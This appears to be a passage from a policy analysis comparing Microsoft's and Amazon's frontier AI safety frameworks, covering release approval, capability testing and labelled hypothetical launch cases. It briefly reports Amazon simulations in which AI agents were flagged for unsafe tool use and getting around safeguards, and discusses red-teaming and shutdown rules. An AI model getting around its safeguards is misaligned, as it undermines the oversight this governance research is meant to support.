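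The appendix seems the better guide, because it sets out what each rating requires. If so, the most important decision for many models is whether to rate them medium or high. A tester who rates a model medium sends it to the ordinary reviewers, and the Executive Officers may never hear of it. Microsoft could clarify this by stating whether the executives approve every model that reaches the deeper assessment or only those rated high or critical.

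### How the rules reach product teams

An engineer building a model is more likely to encounter these rules in the frontier requirements of the Responsible AI Standard than in the framework itself. Microsoft now asks teams a few factual questions and automatically directs them to the requirements that fit their product.

Policy, engineering and research staff maintain guidance that turns the requirements into instructions engineers can use. Internal tools give product, governance and leadership teams ongoing access to the results of risk assessments, adversarial tests and measurements, so an executive could see a problem long before receiving a recommendation.

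A team could meet every requirement and still have to find out elsewhere whose approval to wait for.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports on a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct from Microsoft AI, the part of the company that trains the MAI models. The Code sets out how those models should behave, and Microsoft AI expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. It forbids the models to help with biological weapons or offensive cyberattacks, and requires them to accept attempts to interrupt or shut them down. The shutdown rule addresses part of the loss-of-control risk, for which the framework has no ratings. But a rule for a model's behaviour doesn't determine who would act if testers found a model breaking it. The Code is meant to work alongside the Standard and, "where applicable", the Frontier Governance Framework.

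### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Microsoft changed much more about testing and disclosure than about approval.

| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Executive Officers or their delegates | Same wording |
| Recommendation | Three points | Same wording |
| Internal audit and board oversight | Apply to the framework | Same wording |
| Outside testers | Take part "as appropriate" | Experts independent of the developers decide, and Microsoft discloses their role where applicable |
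| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After material changes to the deployed model's risk profile |
| Reports on dangerous capabilities | No specific commitment | As regulation requires and as appropriate |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Chief Responsible AI Officer | Reviews changes before adoption | Same wording |
| Publication of changes | On adoption, where appropriate | Within 30 days for material changes |
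| Staff concerns | Staff can report them anonymously, with protection from retaliation | Microsoft encourages all staff to report them, with the same protections |

The new rules on outside testers and publication are improvements. The less frequent reviews are worse than before, although annual review is probably more realistic. The change to the deeper assessment could help or hurt. A fixed schedule wastes effort on a model that hasn't changed, but it catches problems that nobody was looking for, such as abilities that the first testers missed but a new technique can draw out. The six-monthly screen would catch some of these. Microsoft also does not say who decides whether a change is material under the new rule.

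In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft states that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy" and instead give outsiders a clearer view of its practices. This is easy to believe about approval, where the wording is identical, but harder to reconcile with the rest of the table. The framework's change log lists adjustments to how often Microsoft repeats the deeper assessment and to which models are in scope, and these look like policy changes.

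Microsoft may mean that its staff already worked this way before February 2026. If so, either they weren't following the six-monthly schedule in the 2025 text, or they were doing more than the new text requires and may still be. The published framework would then only roughly describe what the company does, and the part about Executive Officers could be just as inexact.

### A high cyber rating, from first benchmark to signature

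Suppose Microsoft trains a new model called Alder that poses a risk of cyber misuse. The case is invented, but the developers of Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 model listed this risk among their key concerns. Below, "unassigned" marks each job that the framework gives to nobody in particular.

A lawyer concludes that Alder falls under the frontier-model laws (unassigned). Halfway through pre-training, engineers run the first benchmarks (unassigned). Alder scores 61 per cent on a software engineering test, compared with 52 for the best released model. One engineer thinks this shows frontier capabilities and another wants to wait for the finished model. The first engineer's view prevails (unassigned), and Alder goes on to the deeper assessment.

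The AI Red Team connects Alder to standard hacking tools. The framework doesn't assign this job to any team, but the AI Red Team is the natural choice. Alder finds two unknown flaws in a test copy of a hospital network and combines them to take it over. Internal experts who had no part in building Alder then decide to hire an outside firm, a decision the framework assigns to them. The firm asks ten volunteers with little hacking experience to attack a similar network. Four succeed with Alder, and none succeeds without it.

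The testers disagree about the rating. One wants to rate Alder critical because low-skilled people exploited major weaknesses. Another prefers high because only volunteers with some programming background succeeded. They settle on high (unassigned). The choice affects how tightly Microsoft must guard the model's weights, but both ratings require further review (unassigned).

The developers train Alder to refuse to write attack code, add monitoring for suspicious accounts, and plan to offer the model first to companies that defend networks. Offering it to them first would fit Microsoft's aim that advances in AI favour defenders. The outside firm repeats its experiment (unassigned), and this time one of the ten volunteers succeeds.

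It isn't obvious that Alder is now medium. Medium covers help with simple phishing and some planning, but this volunteer took over a network. On the other hand, one success in ten may be luck, and the early customers will all be defenders. A strict tester would keep the rating at high and ask for more safeguards. If none worked, somebody would have to announce a pause, but nobody is assigned to do that. The testers choose medium, though nobody is assigned that decision either.

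A product manager writes the recommendation, a task the framework doesn't assign to anyone. She argues that Alder has already found flaws in software that hospitals use, and that rival models can do almost as much. Both arguments are fair. She doesn't mention the strict tester's view, and the framework doesn't require her to, although the outside firm's results are in the file.

The file goes to two Executive Officers. One is abroad and has delegated the decision to a vice president whose division will sell Alder. The vice president approves deployment on Tuesday, with the launch due on Friday. The other officer reads the outside firm's report and asks for another month of testing. Neither has broken a rule, and choosing between their decisions is another job that no one has been assigned.

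## How Amazon's framework reaches a launch decision

Unlike Microsoft, Amazon lists by job title the people who must be told about a dangerous test result. Its framework is less clear about which of them decides whether to launch the model. The governance section fills about half a page of the eight-page framework and relies on existing procedures that Amazon has described only briefly in public.

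### Amazon's responsible-AI teams

In 2023 the UK government asked AI companies how they managed dangerous capabilities, including when they would consider it unsafe to keep deploying a model. Amazon's reply, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), sets no such conditions. Amazon wrote that measuring model capabilities was still an evolving science, and that its models at the time added no safety risk beyond that of internet access. The team building a model did much of the testing and called in security specialists or outside firms when it lacked the expertise.

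The firmest rule in the 2023 reply was that Amazon's cloud business could not launch a new product until engineers had dealt with every significant security risk. The business reviewed each product before launch and had specialists try to break into it. Security reviewers could therefore hold up a launch, but mainly over whether someone could attack the product, rather than whether the product could teach someone to attack something else.

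By October 2025 Amazon had a central Responsible AI Governance team, according to the company's report to the OECD. The team works with responsible-AI teams across the company to keep policies consistent and up to date, and to see that people comply with them. Those teams write "builder requirements", rules for the employees who build AI products, and assess how well the builders are meeting them. Amazon wrote that they make these assessments "as implementation continues to advance", so implementation was probably still incomplete.

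The teams assess products against eight dimensions: fairness, explainability, privacy and security, safety, controllability, veracity and robustness, governance, and transparency. Severe risks fit best under safety, which Amazon defines as preventing harmful output and misuse. Controllability, the ability to monitor and steer an AI system, would matter more if a model acted against its operators' wishes.

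Amazon's *Building trust into AI*, an undated article on the company's research site, describes the process for an ordinary product. Claire O'Brien Rajkumar leads the responsible-AI policy and product team, which starts with what another team wants to launch and works out what harm it might do. An image generator, for example, might produce fake pictures of real people or draw every doctor as a white man. Her team then writes rules for how the model should behave, with help from lawyers and security staff, and scientists train and test the model against those rules. Her team also oversees red-teaming. The article does not mention whether it can refuse a launch.

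Amazon has said very little publicly about who leads this work. The article names O'Brien Rajkumar and Rahul Gupta, who leads responsible-AI work inside the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) organisation, which built the Nova models. Amazon does not present either of them as head of the central governance team, and its report to the OECD names no leader. It has not described an executive body like Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, though it may well have one.

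### The three thresholds

Amazon has one Critical Capability Threshold each for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The weapons threshold concerns a non-specialist building a weapon with the model's instruction.

A model crosses the cyber threshold if it would let a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, find new and valuable vulnerabilities and automate exploiting them. As with weapons, the help has to go beyond published research and existing tools. Because the wording joins finding and exploiting with "and", a model that finds serious flaws but leaves the user to write the attack would arguably stay below the threshold, even though a skilled criminal could easily do the rest.

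A model crosses the research threshold only if it could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks, so automating most of that work would not be enough.

A check before public release also comes rather late for this risk. Amazon's own engineers would be the first to use a model that can do AI research, perhaps months before any customer. Amazon's promise on safeguards mostly refers to public deployment, and the company sets no separate condition for internal use. It also does not promise to stop training a model, although the Seoul commitments covered development as well as deployment.

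Amazon applies these rules to "frontier models" without defining the term or setting a computing-power threshold. A very large general-purpose model would clearly count, but someone would have to judge whether a smaller model that specialises in code does, and the framework does not specify who.

### How Amazon tests a model

The main test is the maximal capability evaluation, which is meant to find the limit of what a model can do. Amazon expects to need several methods, because a single evaluation will usually not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold:

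- Automated benchmarks put the same questions to every model, so that testers can compare the scores.
- Red teams, from inside and outside the company, attack the model or try to draw dangerous help out of it.
- Uplift studies give one group of people access to the model and another group only existing resources, then compare how well each group does a task.

Tong Wang, a scientist who works on frontier risks in Amazon's AGI organisation, described the order of these steps in the company's article. Amazon first tests a model on benchmarks. If the model answers questions about weapons of mass destruction with worrying accuracy, people review it, and outside experts judge whether it has crossed a safety boundary.

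This first step is more direct than Microsoft's, which screens for general abilities such as reasoning. A model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at chemistry could go unnoticed in Microsoft's screen but score worryingly high on Amazon's questions. The weakness is that a low score may end the inquiry. The framework does not give the scores that trigger human review or specify who sets them, and Wang acknowledges that errors in either direction have serious consequences.

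Amazon tests models during training, before deployment, and again before any major update that could meaningfully improve their abilities. It sets no fixed interval for retesting, whereas Microsoft repeats its first screen at least every six months. If Amazon keeps selling a model without updating it, the framework does not clearly require retesting.

### Safeguards

When a model reaches a threshold, its development team adds two kinds of protection. Amazon's Safety Measures keep users from drawing out the dangerous ability. They include training the model to refuse, filtering questions and answers, and making it hard for customers to train the refusals away. Security Measures keep intruders from stealing the model's weights or disabling the filters.

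The safeguards evaluation then tests whether these protections work. Amazon gives the example of preventing malicious users from dependably drawing out the ability, which it calls "reliable elicitation". This test is easier to understand than Microsoft's re-rating of a model's capabilities. The framework does not assign the evaluation to anyone, so the developers might end up testing their own protections.

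Some of these protections work only while Amazon runs the model on its own computers. In December 2026 the company released Ergo, a model whose weights anyone can download and modify, as Khaleej Times reported in *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026). People who run Ergo themselves can bypass Amazon's filters, and security against weight theft does not help when the weights are public. The framework does not discuss this kind of release. If such a model crossed a threshold, the executives would have far fewer safeguards to choose from, and they could not withdraw the weights if the release proved to be a mistake.

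### From a test result to a launch

The approval process depends on whether a model has exceeded a threshold. If it has, the testing team must report this to "senior leadership". The report goes to the senior vice president (SVP) for the model development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership reviews the safeguards plan, including how Amazon will measure whether the safeguards work, and approves the safeguards before deployment. It also reviews the safeguards evaluation "as part of a go/no-go decision".

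For a model below every threshold, Amazon promises only that someone will review the results "during launch processes". Here is how the framework divides the jobs in a release decision:

| Job | Model below the thresholds | Model over a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Decide that the framework applies | Not stated | Not stated |
| Test the model | An evaluation team | The same team, which reports to senior leadership |
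| Recommend what to do | Not stated | The development team applies safeguards under a plan whose writer Amazon does not specify |
| Approve the launch | Not stated | Senior leadership approves the safeguards and takes part in the go/no-go decision |
| Check that people followed the framework | Amazon-wide Responsible AI Governance Program | The same programme |

An appendix on security partly fills the middle column. In it, Amazon writes that all its software and AI projects "must undergo and pass a full security and safety review" by a central security team. This is the clearest veto in the document, and it applies to every model. But Amazon mentions it alongside penetration testing and rewards for reporting bugs, so the reviewers probably focus on whether a product is secure, as they did in 2023. They may also look at what a model could teach an attacker, but Amazon does not say so.

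Amazon cannot launch a model if senior leadership refuses to approve its safeguards. The wording on the launch decision itself is looser, because senior leaders review a report "as part of" that decision, which does not necessarily mean they make it. They probably do, since it would be odd to review the evidence and then leave the decision to a more junior launch manager, but the wording would allow that.

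### Who counts as senior leadership

The three recipients appear to be the "senior leadership" Amazon refers to, because it writes that the testers report to senior leadership and lists where the report goes in the next sentence. If so, Amazon's framework is considerably more specific than Microsoft's "Executive Officers", since one can work out who held each post on a given date.

The three probably don't all have a vote, though. "Legal counsel" could be any of the company's lawyers, and company lawyers usually advise on decisions rather than make them. Without counsel, only the senior vice president and the Chief Security Officer would vote, and two people cannot settle a disagreement by majority.

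Amazon's framework does not specify whether a model over a threshold needs one executive's approval or two, or what happens if one approves and the other refuses. Amazon has stricter rules for much smaller decisions, such as the "two-person rules" under which an engineer cannot add code to a product without another engineer's involvement.

Alternatively, "senior leadership" could mean a larger group that includes Andy Jassy, the chief executive, with the three recipients just the first to be told. In that case the Chief Security Officer might receive every report but have no say in the outcome. The first reading fits the text better, but Amazon could clarify this by adding a sentence.

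### Where the testers work

The senior vice president who receives the report also runs the team that built the model, and so has a stake in launching it. But the security chief and a lawyer receive the report too, so the senior vice president cannot keep it secret once the testers have written it.

The testers probably work for the same senior vice president. Gupta and Wang both work in the AGI organisation. Gupta was also on the team that evaluated Nova Premier, then Amazon's most capable model, and that team signed its paper "Amazon Nova Responsible AI" (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, 2025). This evidence is not conclusive, because the article about Gupta and Wang is undated and Amazon has since reorganised.

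Testers who work close to developers see a model early, know how it was trained, and can ask for changes while changes are still easy to make. Amazon also brings in outside firms, whose results are harder for a manager to dismiss.

The duty to report begins only when the testers conclude that a model has exceeded a threshold, and a borderline result leaves them room to conclude that it has not. Their judgment could be influenced even if nobody pressures them, because they may know the launch date, like the people who built the model, and expect the senior vice president to be disappointed. Krishna and colleagues concluded that Nova Premier was "safe for public release", which is closer to a launch recommendation than to a test result.

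A tester who disagreed with a manager's reading could still speak up. Amazon writes that its security culture encourages employees to escalate without blame when in doubt. But the framework does not give a dissenting tester a direct route to the Chief Security Officer. Amazon could fix much of this by sending that officer every frontier evaluation, including those that fall below the threshold. There would be only a handful a year.

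### What the governance programme adds

Amazon plans to incorporate the framework into its Responsible AI Governance Program to provide company-wide visibility into what the framework expects, how it works and whether people are following it. This stated purpose does not include giving the programme a say in launches.

Visibility might help people outside a model team notice if the team skipped the safeguards evaluation. According to the October 2025 report to the OECD, the central governance team also has a role in compliance, so that team would presumably ask for an explanation. But the framework assigns the approval of safeguards to senior leadership, and Amazon does not give the programme the power to approve safeguards or stop a launch, so the programme is best understood as a check on whether others did their jobs.

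Even that is a little uncertain, because Amazon's report to the OECD describes the governance team and the framework in separate answers and does not mention that the incorporation had happened. The similar names suggest that the team may run the programme, but Amazon has not said so.

The check would also be stronger if the programme's leaders had no connection to the model business, but Amazon does not disclose whom they report to. If the programme learns about a skipped step only after launch, it can improve only later decisions. To affect the launch itself, its staff would need the test results early enough to read them before the go/no-go decision.

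### When the executive changes

The most important of the three recipients changed in December 2025, when Jassy announced that Peter DeSantis would take over the AGI organisation from Rohit Prasad, who was leaving the company. CIO Dive reported that DeSantis would report directly to Jassy and lead a new group covering Amazon's AI models, custom chips and quantum computing work. Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher and Berkeley professor, would lead frontier model research within the group.

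Amazon's framework assigns the duty to a post, so Amazon did not need to edit it when DeSantis took over from Prasad. Before the handover, Prasad would have received a threshold report as senior vice president and head scientist for AGI, and afterward DeSantis would. A policy that named Prasad would have been out of date within a year. However, the framework doesn't require a new holder of the post to re-examine safeguards that the previous one approved.

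Prasad had led the creation of Nova for two years, so refusing to launch a Nova model would have meant rejecting his own work. DeSantis came to the job after 27 years at Amazon, where he ran data centres and cloud services. He might be less attached to a particular model, but he would probably depend more on others to explain a biology or cyber evaluation, and the people best placed to explain it work for him.

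It is harder to tell whether the wider job changes the conflict of interest. DeSantis also runs chips and quantum computing, so he has less at stake in any single model than Prasad did. The chips can also run other companies' models, some of which Amazon sells through its Bedrock cloud service. But Jassy justified the new group partly by the benefits of designing models, chips and cloud software together. Ergo runs on Amazon's Trainium3 chips, and Amazon advertises Ergo's speed on them, so holding back a model could hurt a chip's launch.

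DeSantis has also been under public pressure to produce models. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon winds down most flagship AI models in strategy overhaul*, Business Insider reported in July 2026 that Amazon was winding down most of the Nova family and moving resources to Abbeel's group. That December, DeSantis introduced Ergo at Amazon's re:Invent conference, where he said the company had gone "quiet for a little while" and was now ready to keep up the pace customers expect. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* gave his title as senior vice president of foundational AI, custom silicon and quantum computing.

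The conflict is probably about as strong as it was under Prasad, because the same person still answers for the launch and receives the warning. An Amazon spokesperson told Reuters in September 2026, "We don't see it as a choice between progress and safety" (Deccan Chronicle, *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards*, 2026). That may be true of the company over several years, but it is less likely to feel true to an executive who gets a bad test result two weeks before a conference.

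The reorganisation may also have affected the testers. Amazon cut jobs in the AGI organisation in July 2026, and it is not clear whether Gupta's team still does the frontier testing or whether Abbeel's group has testers of its own. Under the December 2025 arrangement, both would report to DeSantis.

### The annual review

Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year and update it "as necessary", so the first review was due by February 2026. Amazon's October 2025 report to the OECD still linked to the February 2025 version, and Amazon did not appear to have published a newer one by early December 2026.

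Amazon may still have kept its promise. Its staff could have reviewed the framework and found nothing to change, and the promise does not include publishing the result. But outsiders cannot tell a review that changed nothing from no review at all. A line on the first page giving the date of the latest review would be enough to show that one took place.

Parts of the text are out of date. Amazon lists its AGI lab in San Francisco among the channels for its safety research, but it closed the lab in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models*. The release of a model with downloadable weights matters more, because Amazon also promised to update the framework when the technology changes significantly.

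### A Nova model over the cyber threshold

Suppose Amazon plans to unveil a model called Nova Heron at re:Invent in the first week of December. The model and everything that follows are invented.

In early October, Heron does much better than earlier Nova models on questions about finding software flaws, well enough to trigger human review. Amazon hires an outside firm, which recruits twelve people with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking and gives them a week to attack some widely used software. Six of them have Heron, and the other six have a search engine and the usual tools. Four people in the first group find a new flaw and get Heron to build and run a working attack on it. Nobody in the second group does.

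The firm concludes that Heron is over the threshold. One of Heron's developers objects that the second group should have had a rival company's model, since anyone can already buy one. Both have a point, because Amazon measures a model against "other publicly available research or tools" but gives internet search as its example of an existing tool. The testing team sides with the firm and reports that conclusion to the senior vice president, the Chief Security Officer and a company lawyer.

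Heron now cannot launch without approved safeguards. The developers train it to refuse requests for attacks, add a filter, and arrange to suspend any account after ten blocked requests. Senior leadership approves the plan. In mid-November the testers make 400 attempts to get a working attack past the safeguards, and 12 (3 per cent) succeed.

The risk from a 3 per cent success rate per attempt depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten has a 26 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.97¹⁰), and one who makes a hundred across ten accounts has a 95 per cent chance. The executives have to decide whether that counts as reliable, and Amazon's framework contains no number to compare it with.

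The senior vice president thinks the safeguards are good enough, because opening ten accounts takes ten sets of payment details and Amazon's fraud team would probably notice. The Chief Security Officer thinks organised criminals do this every day and wants to offer Heron only to verified security companies until the filter improves. The lawyer explains the legal risks and takes no position on the launch.

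If Amazon needs both executives to agree, Heron misses re:Invent or appears there with a much shorter list of customers. If the senior vice president's approval is enough, Heron launches to everyone. The two executives would most likely take the disagreement to the chief executive, who could choose either option or a compromise. That would be sensible, but it isn't in the framework. Amazon would have to publish information about Heron's safety evaluation at launch, but could omit the security chief's objection and who overruled it.

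A slightly different test result would have avoided the argument. Suppose only two of the six people with Heron had succeeded, both with a hint from the firm's staff. The testing team might then reasonably decide that Heron was just short of the threshold. It would not have to report to the Chief Security Officer or the lawyer, and the result would go to whoever reviews such results during the launch process. The central security team would check that nobody could break into Heron, and approve it. The senior vice president might still hear how close Heron had come, because the testers work in the same organisation, but the Chief Security Officer might not.

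## What Microsoft's and Amazon's model releases show in practice

Amazon has published detailed evaluations of two models under its framework. It released Nova Premier on 30 April 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Nova (Amazon)*, and Krishna and colleagues published their evaluation that July. Nova 2 Lite, which is much cheaper than Premier but better at multi-step problems, followed on 2 December 2025, the date given in AI Accountability Lab's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026). *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) appeared eight weeks later. In both papers, a team signing as Amazon Nova Responsible AI concluded that the model was below all three thresholds and safe for public release.

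### Weapons tests on the Nova models

The testers started with standard question sets. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench test whether a model can correct errors in laboratory procedures, and the Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting in experiments with viruses. The testers measured cyberattack skills with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises that a model attempts alone or with guidance. Nova Pro, in the first column, is an older and weaker model.

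| Test (per cent correct or solved) | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 82 | 84 | 82 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 63 | 66 | 71 |
| ProtocolQA | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| BioLP-bench | 10–11 | 23 | 24 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15 | 30 | 29 |
| Cybench, alone | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Cybench, with guidance | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

Premier improved on Nova Pro mainly in laboratory procedures and virology, and hardly at all in recall. On the virology test, both newer models beat expert virologists, who average 22.1 per cent even with internet access. Solving hard problems about experiments is very different from helping a beginner build a weapon, but a score above the experts' is presumably the kind of result that leads Amazon to call in human reviewers.

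Nemesys Insights, an outside assessor, then tested Premier on 120 biology prompts, and three experts scored each answer. The model refused 17 per cent of the prompts and partly deflected another 18 per cent. It answered the remaining 78, including 44 that the experts had said it should definitely not answer. These answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's threshold for biological weapons.

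This is more worrying than the phrase "safe for public release" suggests, but the evidence is weak. Nemesys graded the model's answers but did not compare people who had the model with people who had only a search engine, so the exercise couldn't show how much Premier adds. Krishna and colleagues called the analysis exploratory and promised more rigorous studies for later models.

The study of Nova 2 Lite was much larger, with nearly 800 participants. Nemesys again placed the model below the weapons threshold overall, but found that it gave people meaningful help with the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring on related topics. Krishna and colleagues do not report repeating the study with the stronger filters.

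The word "overall" is a little odd, because Amazon's threshold concerns any one chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model that reliably helped a beginner make and use a radiological device would cross it, even if it helped little with the other three. Better planning is well short of a working device, so Nemesys was probably right that the model had not crossed the threshold. Premier may well have had the same weakness, since it does about as well as Lite on most of the biology tests and the Nemesys prompts for Premier did not cover radiological weapons.

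Amazon also had outside firms test Premier's ordinary safeguards and reported the results in *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier's safety*. PRISM Eval needed an average of 43 attempts to get a harmful answer out of Premier, compared with fewer than 12 for Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 Maverick. ActiveFence flagged 12 per cent of Premier's responses and more than 20 per cent of those from each of two rivals. These comparisons can help customers choose a model, but a model could do better than its rivals in all of them and still exceed a threshold.

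### Cyber tests

Outside assessors did not judge the cyber threshold for either model. Amazon's own security staff did.

They tried to steer Premier into writing malware that security software would miss. They also gave it old versions of open-source programs, with known flaws that the developers had since fixed, to see whether it could find the flaws. Their main finding was that Premier's guardrails worked. When a conversation moved on to advanced techniques, the model declined or Amazon's filters intervened.

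Amazon's framework calls for measuring the most a model can do before checking whether its safeguards hold. Testing with the filters on doesn't measure that reliably, because testers can't easily tell a model that lacks an ability from one that is being blocked from using it. In one Cybench exercise, Premier planned a sound attack but got no credit because the filters stopped it before it wrote the final code. Premier solved only one of the 40 exercises on its own, and I doubt that turning the filters off would have brought it near the threshold. With a stronger model, though, testing this way could miss that it had crossed the threshold.

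Nova 2 Lite did better on Cybench, solving four exercises alone and six with guidance, against Premier's one and three. Amazon calls this a 7.5 per cent improvement, meaning percentage points, though the number solved with guidance doubled. The gains came mostly on easy exercises, and a difference of three could partly be luck. The testers also connected Lite to Hack The Box, a training service with realistic networks to attack. They let it work alone, then gave it extra information where it had failed, and finally had people work alongside it. Lite gave a marginal improvement in cloud security tasks, and the testers found no sign that it would help a moderately skilled person find and exploit valuable new flaws.

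### Research automation and METR's part

The remaining threshold concerns a model that could replace human AI researchers. Amazon tested Premier on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks, and found that it could start them but rarely finish them. In one task, Premier had to repair a deliberately damaged model. It worked out much of the model's structure from error messages but then submitted a version that crashed.

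Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of a model cooperated or competed on a research goal. Other AI models flagged 32.2 per cent of the Premier agents, and 17.4 per cent of the Nova Pro agents, for problems such as unsafe tool use or getting around safeguards. Amazon reviewed the flagged cases and decided that none crossed a threshold. This is plausible, since the research threshold is about replacing researchers, not misbehaviour. But under Microsoft's framework, similar behaviour might count as evidence about loss of control, a risk for which Amazon has no threshold.

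METR reviewed Amazon's transcripts for six of the RE-Bench tasks and its logs from the simulations. It found that every solution failed or fell well short of the reference solutions, and concluded that Premier had not crossed the research threshold. It also noticed that Amazon's filters had been on, and recommended repeating some tests without them.

Amazon published METR's statement on Nova 2 Lite verbatim, which is better than a summary. METR based its view mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon shared. Amazon also gave METR information about the longest possible delay between internal use of the model and its public launch, which is relevant to the risk from internal use.

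Both papers state that the outside reviewers agree the model is safe for public release, but METR's printed statement covers only the research threshold. METR advised on one of three risks, using evidence that Amazon selected, and neither paper suggests that METR could have stopped a launch.

### Whether these results reached senior leadership

Amazon's testers have to report to senior leadership only when a model exceeds a threshold. By their own account, neither Nova Premier nor Nova 2 Lite did, so these releases don't show how well Amazon would handle a model over the threshold.

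Both releases did test the earlier step, in which somebody decides that a worrying result does not quite cross a threshold. Outside assessors helped with this at Amazon. According to Krishna and colleagues, the company sought a "final assessment" from firms such as Nemesys and METR on whether Premier was within the thresholds. Nemesys's analysts have no Nova launch date to meet, though the firm may want Amazon to hire it again. Amazon's own staff made the equivalent judgement on cyberattacks. Amazon does not say where they work, but if they work for the Chief Security Officer, that officer's department saw the cyber results before launch, which the framework did not require.

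If Nemesys had put Lite over the radiological threshold, senior leadership would have had to approve the new safeguards, and testers would have had to check that they worked. Because it put Lite just below, Amazon could add the same filters without either step. Amazon deserves credit for adding them anyway, since its framework requires safeguards only above a threshold.

It is also unclear whether whoever approved the launch knew about the finding. In the technical report published with the Nova 2 models in December 2025, Amazon wrote that its assessments were continuing and that "current evaluations" with Nemesys put the models below the threshold. The passage does not mention the radiological finding. Nemesys may have finished its study after the launch, or Amazon may have left the finding out of a short summary.

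### The other Nova 2 models and Ergo

Amazon tested three of its four Nova 2 models, Lite, Pro and Omni, under its safety framework, and brought in outside assessors for Lite and Pro only. It does not list the fourth, Sonic, which holds spoken conversations, among the tested models. Someone had to decide whether Sonic was a frontier model, and Amazon probably concluded that it was not, which would be reasonable.

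Someone also had to decide how to assess Nova Act, a service that automates tasks in a web browser and runs on a custom version of Lite. Krishna and colleagues treat their results for Lite as "indicative" of the custom version. They may be right, but customising a model to operate a browser could change what it can do, perhaps enough to call for a fresh evaluation under the framework.

Amazon promised to publish safety reports on the other Nova 2 models as they became generally available. Pro and Omni were still in preview in mid-2026, according to systems-analysis.ru, so their reports were not yet due. Some customers already had early access to both models by then, which amounts to a small release as far as misuse is concerned.

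Amazon launched Ergo, a downloadable model, in December 2026. Amazon offers it for writing code and finding bugs, as ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026) reported, so the cyber threshold seems the most relevant. DeSantis said that Ergo beat the other open models Amazon had tested but trailed the latest closed ones, according to MarketBeat. An important detail in any framework evaluation of Ergo is whether the testers switched off the filters and trained away the refusals, as a downloader could.

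### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft's best recent test case is MAI-Thinking-1, a medium-sized reasoning model that the Microsoft AI division built from scratch. Microsoft's 2026 transparency report covers it in one paragraph, within a case study about image generators. The development teams identified harmful content, agentic risks and cyber misuse as the main concerns. Microsoft offered the model to selected customers in a private preview, then tested it more broadly and opened a public preview in August 2026.

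The paragraph contains no rating of low, medium, high or critical, and does not mention the Executive Officers, the Responsible AI Council or the Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* also omits all of these, and refers readers to a separate technical paper for the safety evaluations. The card's fields for training time and the acceptable use policy contain only a note that the provider has not supplied the information. If Microsoft has published a framework rating, it is most likely in the technical paper.

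Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* explains that the company trained the model for safety by penalising harmful answers and unnecessary refusals within the same reward system, according to the severity of the potential harm. Microsoft AI then compared the model with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on safety and helpfulness. This is evidence of how the model responds to dangerous requests, but Microsoft's framework also requires testers to find out what the model could do if someone got past its refusals.

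The model card and the transparency report do not show which path MAI-Thinking-1 took to release. The framework may not have applied, if the model fell outside the frontier-model laws that set the framework's scope. Or it may have applied, and the first screen found no frontier capabilities. In either case the ordinary responsible-AI programme would have handled the release, and the Executive Officers would have had no duty to review it. The model may instead have gone through the deeper assessment and received a rating, perhaps with final approval from the Executive Officers.

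The model seems most likely to have exited the framework's process early. Microsoft AI describes it as among the strongest "in its class", a modest claim beside the best models of mid-2026. The private preview doesn't settle the matter. Limited release is one of the safeguards the framework suggests for risky models, but Microsoft also released Copilot Cowork, an office assistant, in stages.

### Microsoft's other releases

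Microsoft is more specific about who assessed the risks when it describes applications than when it describes models. For Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, the product team worked with the Office of Responsible AI to identify the risks. For Copilot Cowork, the Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team identified them. In its case study on image models, Microsoft says that "assessment teams" reviewed the evidence at every release checkpoint, but not which teams these were or whether they could refuse a release. The statement is about the image models, so it is unclear whether it also covers MAI-Thinking-1.

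Microsoft followed a careful process for ordinary harms in its image models. It tested MAI-Image-1 first without safeguards and then with filters, and it tightened the filters on images of children even though this blocked some harmless requests. For MAI-Image-2, it reviewed more than 2,000 images by hand and assessed the risk as "low". The teams were looking for violence, nudity and harm to children, not help with weapons or cyberattacks, so "low" is not a rating under the Frontier Governance Framework.

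At least one other model has even less documentation. Microsoft named MAI-Vision-1 among its in-house models in October 2025 but had not published a separate model card for it by July 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*. A vision model may be well outside the framework's scope, but outsiders cannot check that without a card.

### Who did which job

The table shows who the companies name for each of the five jobs in a release decision, for the three best-documented releases. "None named" means only that the company does not name a person or body for the job in the relevant documents. For MAI-Thinking-1, those are the model card and the transparency report's case study.

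| Job | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite | MAI-Thinking-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide that the framework applies | None named | None named | None named |
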